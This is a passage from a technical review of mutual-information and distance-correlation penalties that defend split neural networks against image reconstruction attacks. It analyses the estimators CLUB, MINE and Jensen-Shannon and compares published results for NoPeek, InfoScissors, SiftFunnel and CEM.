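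where $|\cdot|$ is the determinant. The first term is the information needed to name the cluster, and the second limits what $z$ reveals about an image's position inside it. For the camera, two clusters with no internal spread give exactly 1 bit. Lowering $\mathcal{L}_C$ raises the lower bound on $h(X|Z)$, and with it the reconstruction error that Xia and colleagues' theorem guarantees.

The bound holds for any distribution of the noiseless features, not only the Gaussian mixture that Xia and colleagues assume, provided that the cluster shares $\pi_j$ and covariances are the true ones over all images. This is because the cluster label has an entropy of $-\sum_j\pi_j\ln\pi_j$ nats however the features are sorted into clusters, and a Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with a given covariance.

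CEM estimates them as it trains:

1. At the start of each epoch, pass all $N$ training images through the encoder, add noise, and fit a mixture of $k$ Gaussians to the results.
2. For each batch, assign every representation to the cluster with the nearest mean. Let $n_j$ be the number that go to cluster $j$.
3. Update the shares and covariances,

$$\pi_j\leftarrow\frac{\pi_j(N-N_{\text{batch}})+n_j}{N},\qquad \Sigma_j\leftarrow\Big(1-\frac{n_j}{\pi_jN}\Big)\Sigma_j+\frac{n_j}{\pi_jN}\,\Delta\Sigma_j,$$

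where $\Delta\Sigma_j$ is the covariance of the new members.

4. Compute $\mathcal{L}_C$, add $\lambda\mathcal{L}_C$ to the loss of whatever defence CEM accompanies, and update the whole network.

Because the cluster means do not appear in $\mathcal{L}_C$, the penalty shrinks the spread within each cluster without pulling the clusters together, so it can preserve class information. Xia and colleagues use three clusters per class, noise with a standard deviation of 0.025, and $\lambda=16$. This weight has less effect than its size suggests, because in the printed update a batch of 128 from 50,000 images makes up only about 0.26% of each covariance, and the encoder can influence the penalty only through that part.

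The covariance estimate is the weak point. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, hence 30 clusters with about 1,670 training images each. Xia and colleagues narrow the representation to eight channels. If each channel is an 8-by-8 grid, $z$ has 512 features, and one covariance matrix has 131,328 separate entries. A batch of 128 adds only about four images per cluster, which can vary around their mean in at most three directions. Because the log-determinant is concave, a noisy covariance estimate gives too low a value on average, so the computed $\mathcal{L}_C$ can fall below the true mutual information. Setting the covariances between features to zero would be safer, because it can only raise the bound and leaves just 512 variances per cluster to estimate. Larger representations require some such simplification anyway, because a full covariance matrix for the 262,144 features of the ResNet-18 set-up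 would have 69 billion entries.

### CLUB

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, avoid modelling $p(z)$ by comparing matched and mismatched pairs. Their contrastive log-ratio upper bound is

$$I_{\text{CLUB}}=\mathbb{E}_{p(x,z)}\big[\ln p(z|x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\mathbb{E}_{p(z)}\big[\ln p(z|x)\big].$$

The first term measures how likely each representation is given its own image, and the second measures how likely it is given a random image. The density $p(z)$ is the average of $p(z|x)$ over images, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Hence $\ln p(z)\ge\mathbb{E}_x\ln p(z|x)$, so $I_{\text{CLUB}}\ge I(X;Z)$, with equality only when $X$ and $Z$ are independent.

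If the device adds Gaussian noise of fixed variance $\sigma^2$, the formula simplifies to

$$I_{\text{CLUB}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert f_e(X)-f_e(X')\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

the average squared distance between the noiseless features of two random images, divided by twice the noise variance. This grows in proportion to the signal's variance, while mutual information grows only with its logarithm. The difference is large even for one feature, as these values in bits show:

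| Encoder | True $I(X;Z)$ | Fixed prior, best scale | Gaussian clusters | CLUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian pixel, noise variance 0.1 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 14.4 |
| Camera sending ±3, noise variance 1 | 0.99 | 1.66 | 1.00 | 13.0 |

CLUB is a safe but imprecise penalty. It penalizes most strongly the images whose representations are furthest apart, and these often belong to different classes.

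Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *InfoDecom*, derive almost the same expression in a different way. They use CLUB as a guide and penalise the mean of $\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2$ over random pairs, which equals $2\sigma^2 I_{\text{CLUB}}$ when the noise is fixed and the features in the formula are noiseless. An encoder can lower this penalty by shrinking all its features. That hides information if the noise stays fixed, but InfoDecom calculates the noise needed for a chosen privacy level. Under both published noise rules that Deng and colleagues describe, the noise shrinks in proportion to the features, so uniform shrinking would achieve nothing.

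Sometimes the defender has no formula for $p(z|x)$, for example because the noise enters at an early layer and later layers transform it. The variational version, vCLUB, fits a model $q_\theta(z|x)$ instead, usually a Gaussian whose mean and variance come from a small network:

$$\hat I_{\text{vCLUB}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ln q_\theta(z_i|x_i)-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ln q_\theta(z_j|x_i)\Big].$$

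Here $N$ is the batch size. For each batch, training first updates $q_\theta$ to give matched pairs a higher likelihood, then updates the encoder to lower the estimate. The double sum requires $N^2$ likelihoods, but drawing one random $z_j$ for each image reduces this to order $N$ and keeps the estimate correct on average.

vCLUB is an upper bound only under a condition on the fitted model. With $q_\theta(x,z)=q_\theta(z|x)\,p(x)$, Cheng and colleagues prove that $I\le I_{\text{vCLUB}}$ if

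$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x,z)\,\|\,q_\theta(x,z)\big)\le\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)p(z)\,\|\,q_\theta(x,z)\big).$$

In words, the model must resemble matched pairs at least as closely as shuffled ones. A model that ignores $x$ gives a vCLUB estimate of zero and fails this condition whenever $x$ and the representation are dependent. A Gaussian model with a linear mean fails in this way on the four-point encoder from the discussion of squared correlation, with a little noise added to give it a density. The best-fitting line is flat, so matched and shuffled pairs are equally likely under the model. vCLUB is then 0, although the mutual information is close to 2 bits.

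An outdated model can give a worse estimate than a weak one. Suppose $q_\theta$ has correctly learned that $z$ is the Gaussian pixel $x$ plus noise of variance 0.1, and the encoder then flips the sign and sends $-x$ plus noise. The score drops from $+10$ nats to $-10$, although an attacker can recover $x$ as well as before. The next updates of $q_\theta$ correct the error, but if the encoder changes faster than the model, it can keep getting low scores without hiding $x$ any better.

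Cheng and colleagues tested vCLUB on 20-dimensional Gaussian pairs with known mutual information of 2 to 10 nats, in batches of 64, and found that it had the lowest bias of the methods they compared. This is odd because the exact CLUB value for those pairs at 10 nats is $20(e-1)\approx34.4$ nats, so an accurate $q_\theta$ would have greatly overestimated the mutual information. Their network had only 15 hidden units, so it probably fitted the distribution imperfectly and produced an underestimate that offset the looseness of the bound. The test is therefore poor evidence that a fitted CLUB score can measure mutual information. A tighter upper bound, which approximates $p(z)$ by averaging $p(z|x_j)$ over the other images in the batch, did well on the same Gaussians but became numerically unstable when they trained networks with it.

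### MINE

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced MINE, which needs neither density. It trains a critic, a network $T$ that takes an image and a representation and returns one number, and uses the inequality

$$I(X;Z)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p(x,z)}[T]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(z)}\big[e^{T}\big].$$

The two sides are equal when $T$ is $\ln\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)p(z)}$ plus any constant. For each batch, the critic scores the matched pairs, then scores the same images with the representations shuffled among them, and its weights are updated to increase the right-hand side. Taking the logarithm of a batch average biases the plain gradient, so Belghazi and colleagues replace the gradient's denominator with a moving average over recent batches. Computation grows linearly with the batch size, but the critic takes whole images and representations as input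 and must keep training alongside the encoder.

MINE gives a lower bound, which creates a problem for a defender who wants to minimise it. A critic that returns the same number for every pair gives zero for any encoder at all. An encoder can therefore reach a low score by moving information into a form that the current critic cannot read. To prevent this, the critic has to keep relearning while the encoder changes:

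$$\min_{f_e}\;\max_{T}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{p(x,z)}[T]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(z)}\big[e^{T}\big]\Big).$$

In practice, the critic gets one or more updates for each encoder update. Even a well-trained critic detects only the dependence that its architecture and training time allow, and an attacker may have a larger network and more time.

Cheng and colleagues consider lower bounds unsuitable for minimisation, but their own experiments only partly support this. In one, a classifier trained on plain handwritten digits was tested on digits from a second collection, and the penalty was used to separate each image's content from its source. Accuracy on the second collection was 93.7% with CLUB, 88.4% with MINE, which is a lower bound, and 76.4% with the fixed-prior bound. These figures measure accuracy rather than leakage, so they show only that a retrained critic can supply useful gradients.

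MINE has an advantage when the noise has no simple formula. Belghazi and colleagues used it as a penalty for encoders that received noise along with the image or had noise added to the image. The fixed-prior bound cannot be computed directly for these encoders. However, MINE's estimates have high variance, because a few shuffled pairs with large $T$ can dominate the average of $e^T$. *A Perspective on Neural Capacity Estimation* (2022) reviews several variants meant to reduce this variance, including SMILE.

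### The Jensen-Shannon estimator

Noorbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Inf2Guard*, propose a defence against reconstruction and two other kinds of attack on training data. According to Deng and colleagues, it approximates mutual information through the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The usual form of this estimator is

$$\max_T\;\mathbb{E}_{p(x,z)}\big[-\mathrm{sp}(-T)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(z)}\big[\mathrm{sp}(T)\big],\qquad \mathrm{sp}(a)=\ln(1+e^a).$$

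This is the training objective of an ordinary classifier that distinguishes matched pairs from shuffled ones. The training loop and amount of computation are the same as for MINE. For large $T$, $\mathrm{sp}$ grows linearly, whereas $e^T$ grows exponentially, so no single pair can dominate the average and training is steadier.

With the best possible critic, the value is $2\,\mathrm{JSD}-2\ln2$, where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between matched and shuffled pairs. If a coin toss decides whether you see a matched or a shuffled pair, JSD is the information the pair gives you about the toss, so it can never exceed 1 bit. Twice the JSD never exceeds $I(X;Z)$, so this estimator also gives a lower bound and needs a retrained critic.

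The ceiling of 1 bit matters for images. Suppose an encoder sends one of $M$ equally likely images unchanged:

| Number of images $M$ | 4 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| JSD (bits) | 0.55 | 0.994 | 0.99999 |

Halving the mutual information from 20 bits to 10 barely changes the Jensen-Shannon score. The gradient also shrinks, because the objective is nearly flat when the critic's output probabilities are close to 0 or 1 for every pair. The penalty therefore has little effect on the encoder until shuffled pairs become hard to distinguish from real ones, and an undefended image encoder is usually very far from that point.

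### What a finite sample can establish

No amount of ingenuity makes a large lower bound reliable. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that takes $N$ sample pairs and returns a number that is a valid lower bound with probability at least 0.99, whatever the distribution. For $N\ge50$, they prove that with probability at least 0.96 the number it returns is at most

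$$2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}.$$

Their informal argument for MINE's inequality starts with a critic that returns its maximum value $F$ on every matched pair in the sample and 0 on every shuffled pair. The estimate is then $F$, which could be very large. But a kind of shuffled pair that occurs one time in $N$ has at least a one-in-four chance of being absent from the sample. If the critic returns $F$ on such pairs, the true average of $e^T$ is at least $e^F/N$. A valid lower bound must account for this possibility, so it cannot exceed $F-\ln(e^F/N)=\ln N$.

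This contradicts a theorem in the MINE paper that a moderate number of samples is enough for accurate estimates. McAllester and Stratos found a mistake in the proof, which applies a standard inequality for averages of bounded variables using the range of the critic $T$ instead of the range of $e^T$. With the correct range, the number of samples required grows exponentially with the range of $T$. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) later derived error bounds for MINE that also account for the critic's limited size.

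For 50,000 training images, the limit $2\ln N+5$ is 26.6 nats, or 38 bits. A small colour photograph with 3,072 values and 3 bits of information in each carries about 9,200 bits. To certify that a representation leaks even 1,000 bits, a defender would need more than $10^{149}$ images. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) expresses the same limit as a sample size that must grow exponentially with the mutual information.

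Estimates without a guarantee can exceed the limit, but they tend to fall short of the truth. McAllester and Stratos trained several estimators on 128-dimensional Gaussian pairs, with 3,000 batches of 128, and tuned each to come as close as possible to the known answer. The final estimates, in nats, were:

| True value | 4.13 | 18.41 | 106.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| Critic trained with Jensen-Shannon | 1.50 | 5.55 | 13.41 |
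| Difference of entropies | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |

The estimates in the second row come from putting a critic trained with the Jensen-Shannon objective into a different lower bound, so they can exceed the JSD ceiling. A real defender doesn't know the true mutual information and so can't tune the estimator to match it. McAllester and Stratos also report that MINE was highly unstable at large values.

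The last row is their own proposal. It fits one probability model to a variable alone and another to the same variable given its partner, then subtracts the two estimated entropies. In general the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because both models have errors. A defender who chose the noise is in a better position, because $h(Z|X)$ is then known exactly. Only the model $r$ of $Z$ alone has an error, and it always acts in the safe direction:

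$$I(X;Z)\le\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln r(Z)\big]-h(Z|X).$$

The fixed-prior bound is the special case in which $r$ is not fitted. A better density model tightens this upper bound, and the theorem does not rule that out because it applies only to lower bounds. The right-hand side is an average over images. If its terms have a known maximum, a few thousand held-out images can estimate it with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. The images must be held out because a flexible $r$ can memorise the representations it was fitted to, which would make the estimated leak too small.

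Because MINE estimates a lower bound on mutual information, an image encoder with a low MINE estimate could leak a few bits or thousands. Limiting the leak requires a low upper bound, computed for the noise that the device actually adds.

### The case for distance correlation

Distance correlation works on deterministic encoders, needs no noise model or auxiliary network, and can be computed from each batch with one formula. Liu and colleagues chose it as a training penalty in SiftFunnel and used MINE only for measurement, because estimating mutual information takes a lot of computation and large samples. Deng and colleagues avoided vCLUB's fitted model because training it is laborious and poor settings can heavily bias the estimate.

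The fixed-prior bound avoids those objections because it doesn't use a fitted network. Its computation grows linearly with batch size, whereas a table of distances grows quadratically. The bound also limits what an attacker can recover. For the four-point encoder, the squared distance correlation was only 0.31 even though an attacker could recover the pixel perfectly, while any valid upper bound on mutual information would be at least 2 bits. However, the method adds noise to every message the device sends, which reduces accuracy. The bound may also be too high to be useful, since a limit of several thousand bits on a small photograph rules out very little.

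### Checking an estimator

An engineer can test an estimator before relying on it by using Gaussian data, for which the mutual information is known exactly. Pairs of $d$-dimensional Gaussians with correlation $\rho$ between matching coordinates have mutual information $-\tfrac d2\ln(1-\rho^2)$. The test should match the real problem in dimension, batch size and amount of information. With $d=3{,}072$ and $\rho=0.5$, the true value is 442 nats, and an estimator that returns 15 nats will not do better on photographs. Good results at 2 to 10 nats are little evidence that an estimator is accurate at hundreds of nats.

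Gaussian pairs are an easy case, so the next step is to distort one side without changing the mutual information. Cheng and colleagues did this by multiplying one side by an invertible matrix and cubing each coordinate of the result. Belghazi and colleagues ran a similar test with cubes and sines.

The true mutual information is unknown for the real encoder, but the engineer can test the estimator on processed copies of $z$. The estimate should stay the same under any reversible map, such as rotating the features or multiplying them by ten, and should not rise if the engineer drops half the features or adds more noise. If any processing raises the estimate, the estimator had missed something in the original $z$, and an attacker can apply the same processing. On the four-point encoder, vCLUB with a linear mean gives an estimate of zero, but the estimate jumps after $z$ is passed through $(17z-5z^3)/6$,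 which recovers the pixel.

The shuffling check suggested for distance correlation also works here, and should bring the estimate close to zero. McAllester and Stratos applied it to their difference-of-entropies estimator, which gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and $-2.4$ bits after shuffling. The check can detect an estimator that finds dependence where there is none, but not one that misses real dependence, since a critic that always returns the same number passes.

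The most informative test of a penalty that uses a critic or a fitted model comes after training. The engineer freezes the encoder, trains a larger critic from scratch, and uses it to estimate the mutual information on images that neither the encoder nor the new critic has seen. If this estimate is well above the final one from training, the encoder had learned to retain information in a form the old critic could not detect.

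## What experiments on images found about reconstruction and accuracy

Researchers usually test a dependence penalty by training one network with it and one without, then attacking both. Most have used small photographs, especially those in CIFAR-10, whose pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who ignores $z$ and always guesses the average colour therefore gets a mean squared error of about 0.06, or a PSNR of about 12 dB. A PSNR well below 12 dB on CIFAR-10 means the attack itself went wrong, since guessing the average colour would have been more accurate.

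### NoPeek and its retest

In 2020, Vepakomma and colleagues tested NoPeek by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, on retinal photographs showing different degrees of diabetic eye disease, and on UTKFace, a collection of faces labeled by age, race and gender. They then ran a decoder attack, training the decoder on 90% of the held-out images and testing it on the rest.

In one of Vepakomma and colleagues' networks, the penalty cut distance correlation from 0.6 to 0.22 with a much smaller loss of accuracy. On UTKFace, the penalised network reached an accuracy of 0.82. The decoder returned faces that resembled the average face in the collection, and the researchers judged most of them unidentifiable by eye. For comparison, they obscured another network's representations with uniform noise, which also stopped reconstruction but reduced accuracy to chance. This baseline is easy to beat, because milder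 noise might have preserved some accuracy.

The attack was weak by later standards. On CIFAR-10, the decoder reproduced images poorly even from the undefended network, and Vepakomma and colleagues showed sample images instead of reporting numerical errors. On the retinal photographs, the decoder lost some fine blood vessels even without the penalty, and more with it.

Titcombe, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks*, retested NoPeek on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained a small convolutional classifier on 40,000 images and a decoder on 5,000 others. Distance correlation fell as they raised the penalty weight, while accuracy barely changed:

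| Penalty weight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.04% | 97.80% | 97.90% |
| Distance correlation | 0.472 | 0.390 | 0.368 |

Networks trained with a little noise and no penalty scored about 0.80. The reconstructions changed less than the score did. With a higher penalty weight, the decoder returned more generic digits, without the slant of the original handwriting, but they were still coherent and of the right class. Random noise at a scale of 0.5 obscured individual features but left the broad shape, and at 1.0 it destroyed the reconstructions.

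Titcombe and colleagues suggest using NoPeek to hide the class, such as whether a patient has a disease, and noise to hide the individual, as in face recognition. But their description of the pictures suggests that NoPeek hides the individual instead, since the penalty removed the individual handwriting and left the class readable. In a medical service, NoPeek could therefore hide what is distinctive about a patient's scan but still reveal the diagnosis.

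They also found that noise during training raised the distance correlation of penalised networks. At a penalty weight of 0.5, it rose from 0.368 without noise to 0.437 with noise of scale 0.5. They suggest that the noise cancels some of the penalty's effect. Small-batch bias is another possible cause, since they trained in batches of only 32 and independent noise makes the distances between representations more alike.

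### InfoScissors and an attacker with 40 images

In *PrivaScissors*, Duan, Sun and colleagues (2023) instead used vCLUB to penalise mutual information. Later papers call their defence InfoScissors. Their penalty fits a one-layer decoder to predict the image from the representation, so the encoder trains against a simulated attacker. They split ResNet-18 after its first convolutional layer, where a representation still looks much like the image, and also kept the last block on the device to hide the prediction.

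On CIFAR-10, InfoScissors reduced the SSIM of a decoder attack's reconstructions to below 0.2 and lowered accuracy by less than two points. At about 76% accuracy, SSIM was 0.16 with InfoScissors and 0.74 with a version of MID, an information-bottleneck defence. A white-box optimisation attack did no better against InfoScissors.

The decoder had only 40 images to learn from, or 400 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Forty were enough to invert the weaker defences, but an encoder trained to resist decoders may take more examples to invert. Titcombe and colleagues found that the number of examples matters even without a defence. Their decoder recovered the class of most images but not the details when trained on 250 digits, and recovered many of the details too when trained on 1,250. Duan and colleagues report that InfoScissors also resisted the attack when the attacker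 had more images.

Liu and colleagues got a very different result when they retested InfoScissors for their SiftFunnel paper. They trained their decoder on about 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 250 times as many as in the original test, and it reconstructed the photographs with an SSIM of 0.98 and a PSNR of 27.2 dB. They also cut the network a little deeper, after the first residual block, which should have made the attack harder. The retest shows that the original result cannot be relied on against an attacker with many training images, but it does not prove that the extra images caused the difference, because the two studies also differ in image size and training settings.

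### SiftFunnel's loss and architecture

SiftFunnel combines several penalties with a redesigned encoder. Its full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\mathrm{LS}(y)\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{R}_n^2(X,Z)+\lambda_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Pearson}}+\tau\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the task loss, which compares the network's predicted probabilities $f(x)$ with smoothed labels. Smoothing takes some probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. Liu and colleagues set the smoothing level to 0.35, so the target on CIFAR-10 is 0.685 for the correct class and 0.035 for each of the other nine. They expect smoothing to draw images of the same class slightly closer together in the representation. The second and third terms are squared distance correlation and the channel-to-channel Pearson term. The last term adds up the absolute values of the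 features, which pushes many of them to zero, and its weight $\tau$ is below 0.01.

Liu and colleagues set the weights to $\lambda_1=3.5$, $\lambda_2=0.8$ and $\lambda_3=0.6$ for CIFAR-10, and to 5.0, 0.1 and 0.1 for FaceScrub, which has 530 people. This change lowered the weight of distance correlation relative to the task loss from 0.23 to 0.02. They say only that a new kind of data requires new settings, but one would expect a change in this direction when the task needs much more information about the image.

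The "funnel" is three narrow convolutional layers at the end of the encoder. They process single positions, then 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 neighbourhoods, and reduce the output to a few channels. Attention blocks before and after the funnel learn which channels and positions matter for the task and scale down the rest. On the server, an extra module expands $z$ before the remaining layers use it.

With ResNet-18 cut after its first residual block, these changes reduced the average number of non-zero features from 182,134 to 4,028 and the encoder's parameters from 149,824 to 78,864. However, the smaller encoder was slower in a timing test, taking 2.2 milliseconds instead of 1.2 to process one image on an ordinary processor, and 6.9 instead of 3.9 on a graphics card.

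### Decoder attacks against optimisation attacks

Liu and colleagues compared SiftFunnel with four similar defences: MID, VIB, BiDO and InfoScissors. MID and VIB apply the information bottleneck, while BiDO uses HSIC to lower the dependence between input and features and raise the dependence between features and labels. In the main set-up, the device ran the first two of a classifier's four convolutional blocks. The optimisation attacker had white-box access, while the decoder attacker had about 10,000 CIFAR-10 images or, for FaceScrub, photographs of other celebrities from CelebA. The table gives PSNR in decibels, and lower values are better for the defender.

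| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Optimisation | Decoder | FaceScrub accuracy | Optimisation | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 28.3 | 32.5 | 88.3% | 37.6 | 32.4 |
| MID | 81.5% | 50.5 | 34.5 | 79.5% | 32.3 | 32.1 |
| BiDO | 84.1% | 6.5 | 19.3 | 88.0% | 39.1 | 32.2 |
| VIB | 88.2% | 7.3 | 28.5 | 88.1% | 6.1 | 29.6 |
| InfoScissors | 83.5% | 7.2 | 26.9 | 81.6% | 6.1 | 27.0 |
| SiftFunnel | 85.5% | 6.5 | 14.1 | 85.4% | 6.2 | 17.3 |

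On CIFAR-10, the optimisation attack reached only 6 to 8 dB against every defence except MID, far worse than a blank picture, because the search got stuck. These low scores are weak evidence about how much information $z$ contains. With VIB, for example, a decoder reading the same representations reached 28.5 dB, only 4 dB below its result on the undefended network. A white-box attacker can run both attacks and keep the better picture, so each defence should be judged by the higher of its two PSNRs. On that measure, VIB and InfoScissors offered little protection on either dataset, and MID offered none despite lowering accuracy by 7 to 9 points.

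BiDO was much less consistent. It held the decoder to 19.3 dB on CIFAR-10, but on FaceScrub, and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, both attacks exceeded 31 dB. Liu and colleagues attribute this to BiDO's sensitivity to kernel width and report that they found no good balance with ResNet-18 despite extensive tuning. In both failed cases, accuracy was within 0.4 points of the undefended network's, so the penalty may hardly have affected those encoders.

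SiftFunnel had the best decoder result in the table, but the comparison is uneven because its encoder was redesigned. Liu and colleagues also tested a defence that adds the first half of an autoencoder to the device, without a dependence penalty. Against this defence, the decoder reached 17.5 dB on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose to 90.6%. On FaceScrub it reached 16.9 dB, slightly worse for the attacker than SiftFunnel's 17.3, although accuracy was two points lower. Narrowing the representation can therefore account for much of the protection, though this encoder has about 2.4 million parameters and SiftFunnel's about 15,000.

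Both defences did worse against a gray-box attacker, whose decoder had extra layers to match the deeper encoder. On FaceScrub, this attacker's reconstructions reached 21.3 dB against the autoencoder, and 20.1 dB with an SSIM of 0.83 against SiftFunnel.

### Taking SiftFunnel apart

The strongest result in the paper is for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. SiftFunnel reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 88.4% and held a gray-box decoder to 10.3 dB. Liu and colleagues then removed one part of the defence at a time, retrained, and repeated the attack:

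| Version | Accuracy | Error (MSE) | PSNR (dB) | MINE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SiftFunnel | 88.43% | 0.2790 | 10.3 | 0.48 |
| Without smoothed labels and KL loss | 88.59% | 0.0850 | 15.5 | 0.79 |
| Without the penalty on feature size | 88.48% | 0.0789 | 15.8 | 0.82 |
| Without the funnel | 90.33% | 0.0594 | 17.1 | 0.89 |
| Without attention blocks | 88.45% | 0.0525 | 17.6 | 0.88 |
| Without the Pearson term | 88.83% | 0.0492 | 17.9 | 0.86 |
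| Without distance correlation | 88.77% | 0.0268 | 20.5 | 0.95 |
| No defence | 90.43% | 0.0010 | 34.7 | 0.97 |

Removing distance correlation had the largest effect, cutting the reconstruction error to about a tenth, so Liu and colleagues call this nonlinear constraint critical. But removing any other part also cut the error by at least two thirds, including the penalty on feature size, whose weight is below 0.01. It would be surprising if each of six parts provided most of the protection.

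A more likely explanation is that the error for the full defence is too high. The errors in this table match their PSNR values only if Liu and colleagues added up the three colour channels, so a blank picture would score about 0.19 on their scale. The gray-box decoder's error of 0.279 is worse than that, and worse than the 0.196 that a black-box decoder reached against the same defence with less knowledge of the encoder. A gray-box attacker could always use the black-box attack or the blank picture instead. The gray-box decoder evidently failed to learn a mapping that worked on new images, so its error is weak evidence of how much information $z$ contained.

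If the starting figure is inflated, the apparent contribution of every part is too. This affects the last two rows less. Without distance correlation, the other penalties and the new architecture still lowered PSNR from 34.7 to 20.5 dB, so they provided a large share of the protection on their own. It is also hard to separate the contributions of each part in other combined defences, such as Deng and colleagues' InfoDecom, which uses mutual-information suppression, noise and the removal of visual information.

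### When the server is the attacker

Another test in the same paper better shows what SiftFunnel's representations reveal. Liu and colleagues attacked the features that the server's extra module produces by expanding $z$. A decoder reconstructed images from these features with an error of 0.0521, a PSNR of 17.6 dB and an SSIM of 0.82, compared with 0.2790, 10.3 dB and 0.30 from $z$ itself. The MINE estimate of mutual information with the image rose from 0.48 for $z$ to 0.89 for the expanded features.

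The server computes the expanded features from $z$ alone, so by the data-processing inequality the expansion cannot have raised the true mutual information. It made the information easier for both MINE's critic and the attacker's decoder to use. The estimate of 0.48 for $z$ was therefore too low, which made the reduction in leakage look larger than it was. Compared with 0.97 for the undefended network, 0.48 is a fall of 51%, while the estimate of 0.89 for the expanded features is a fall of only 8%.

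MINE's estimates in this paper are hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues describe them as lying between 0 and 1, which suggests they were rescaled. The estimate was 0.057 for their undefended four-block classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for the undefended ResNet-18, yet a decoder reconstructed images almost perfectly from both.

A similar limit applies to the reconstruction error. Anyone who has $z$ and the server's module can compute the expanded features and then run the decoder, so the best attack on $z$ has an error of at most 0.0521. Liu and colleagues call access to the server's module a strong assumption because it requires complete knowledge of the server's part of the network, but in split inference the server has that knowledge. When the server is the attacker, the relevant results are 17.6 dB and an SSIM of 0.82, and the headline error of 0.279 is more than five times too high.

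The headline figure is also unreliable for an attacker who intercepts $z$ on its way to the server, even though they lack the module's weights. They could put similar expansion layers at the front of a decoder and train the layers and decoder together. Liu and colleagues trained the module for classification, so layers trained for reconstruction might recover even more.

Liu and colleagues point out that SiftFunnel, at 17.6 dB, still did better than the other defences in the ResNet-18 comparison. The decoder reached 27.2 dB against InfoScissors and at least 23.2 dB against the autoencoder. But they attacked those defences only through $z$, and a better decoder might have produced better reconstructions there too. They did not repeat the server-side test on FaceScrub.

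### Adding conditional entropy maximisation

Xia and colleagues designed CEM to be added to other defences, and they tested distance correlation against a stronger attacker. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FaceScrub, the device ran the first two convolutional layers of VGG11. For TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it ran the first four of ResNet-20. Every defence narrowed the representation to eight channels, and they also report the effect of this bottleneck alone. Both attackers had full access to the network and its training images. One used a decoder with eight residual blocks, and the other trained the same kind of decoder as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains it to produce realistic pictures.

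The table shows the decoder's error on new CIFAR-10 images, with and without CEM. ResSFL and PATROL train the encoder against a simulated attacker, and the last row combines that approach with noise.

| Defence | Accuracy | Error | Accuracy with CEM | Error with CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.86% | 0.0014 | – | – |
| Bottleneck only | 90.87% | 0.0041 | 90.69% | 0.0058 |
| Distance correlation | 89.52% | 0.0082 | 89.80% | 0.0093 |
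| Distance correlation and noise | 87.19% | 0.0159 | 87.08% | 0.0174 |
| ResSFL | 89.68% | 0.0240 | 90.11% | 0.0251 |
| PATROL | 89.58% | 0.0293 | 89.67% | 0.0335 |
| Simulated attacker and noise | 87.78% | 0.0336 | 87.62% | 0.0355 |

Adding distance correlation to the plain bottleneck doubled the reconstruction error and lowered accuracy by 1.35 points. PSNR fell from 23.8 to 20.9 dB. In SiftFunnel, PSNR fell by a similar amount, from 20.5 dB without distance correlation to 17.6 dB with it, if one uses the server-side attack for the full defence. Two studies with different networks and attackers therefore suggest that the penalty lowers PSNR by about 3 dB. The agreement is rough because nobody ran the server-side attack on SiftFunnel without distance correlation.

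ResSFL and PATROL had about the same accuracy as distance correlation, but attackers' reconstruction error was roughly three times as high. Part of that advantage may come from the test, since both methods train against the same general kind of decoder that the test uses to attack them. Even so, these results give little reason to choose distance correlation except for its simpler training.

CEM raised the reconstruction error for every defence in the table with almost no change in accuracy. The error on new images, averaged over all the defences and both attacks, rose by 12.9% on CIFAR-10, 17.7% on TinyImageNet, 40.1% on FaceScrub and 44.8% on CIFAR-100. On training images it rose by 19.4% to 48.2%, with the largest increase on FaceScrub. The errors themselves are small, and an increase of 12.9% lowers PSNR by about 0.5 dB and one of 48.2% by 1.7 dB, which would be hard to see in a picture.

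Faces were harder to protect. On FaceScrub, distance correlation with CEM reduced accuracy from the undefended network's 86.7% to 83.8%, and the decoder still reached a PSNR of 23.3 dB and an SSIM of 0.83. Combining noise, a simulated attacker and CEM gave the best protection, lowering PSNR to 16.8 dB and SSIM to 0.67, but accuracy fell to 80.3%. Xia and colleagues suggest that facial features and identity are too closely linked for a defence to remove one and keep the other.

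On CIFAR-100, CEM's benefit depended heavily on the attack. When Xia and colleagues added CEM to the plain bottleneck, the decoder's reconstruction error rose from 0.0007 to 0.0059, more than eightfold. The GAN-based attack's error on the same representations rose only from 0.0008 to 0.0020. A study using only the decoder would therefore have overestimated CEM's protection by a factor of about three.

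### Where to cut the network

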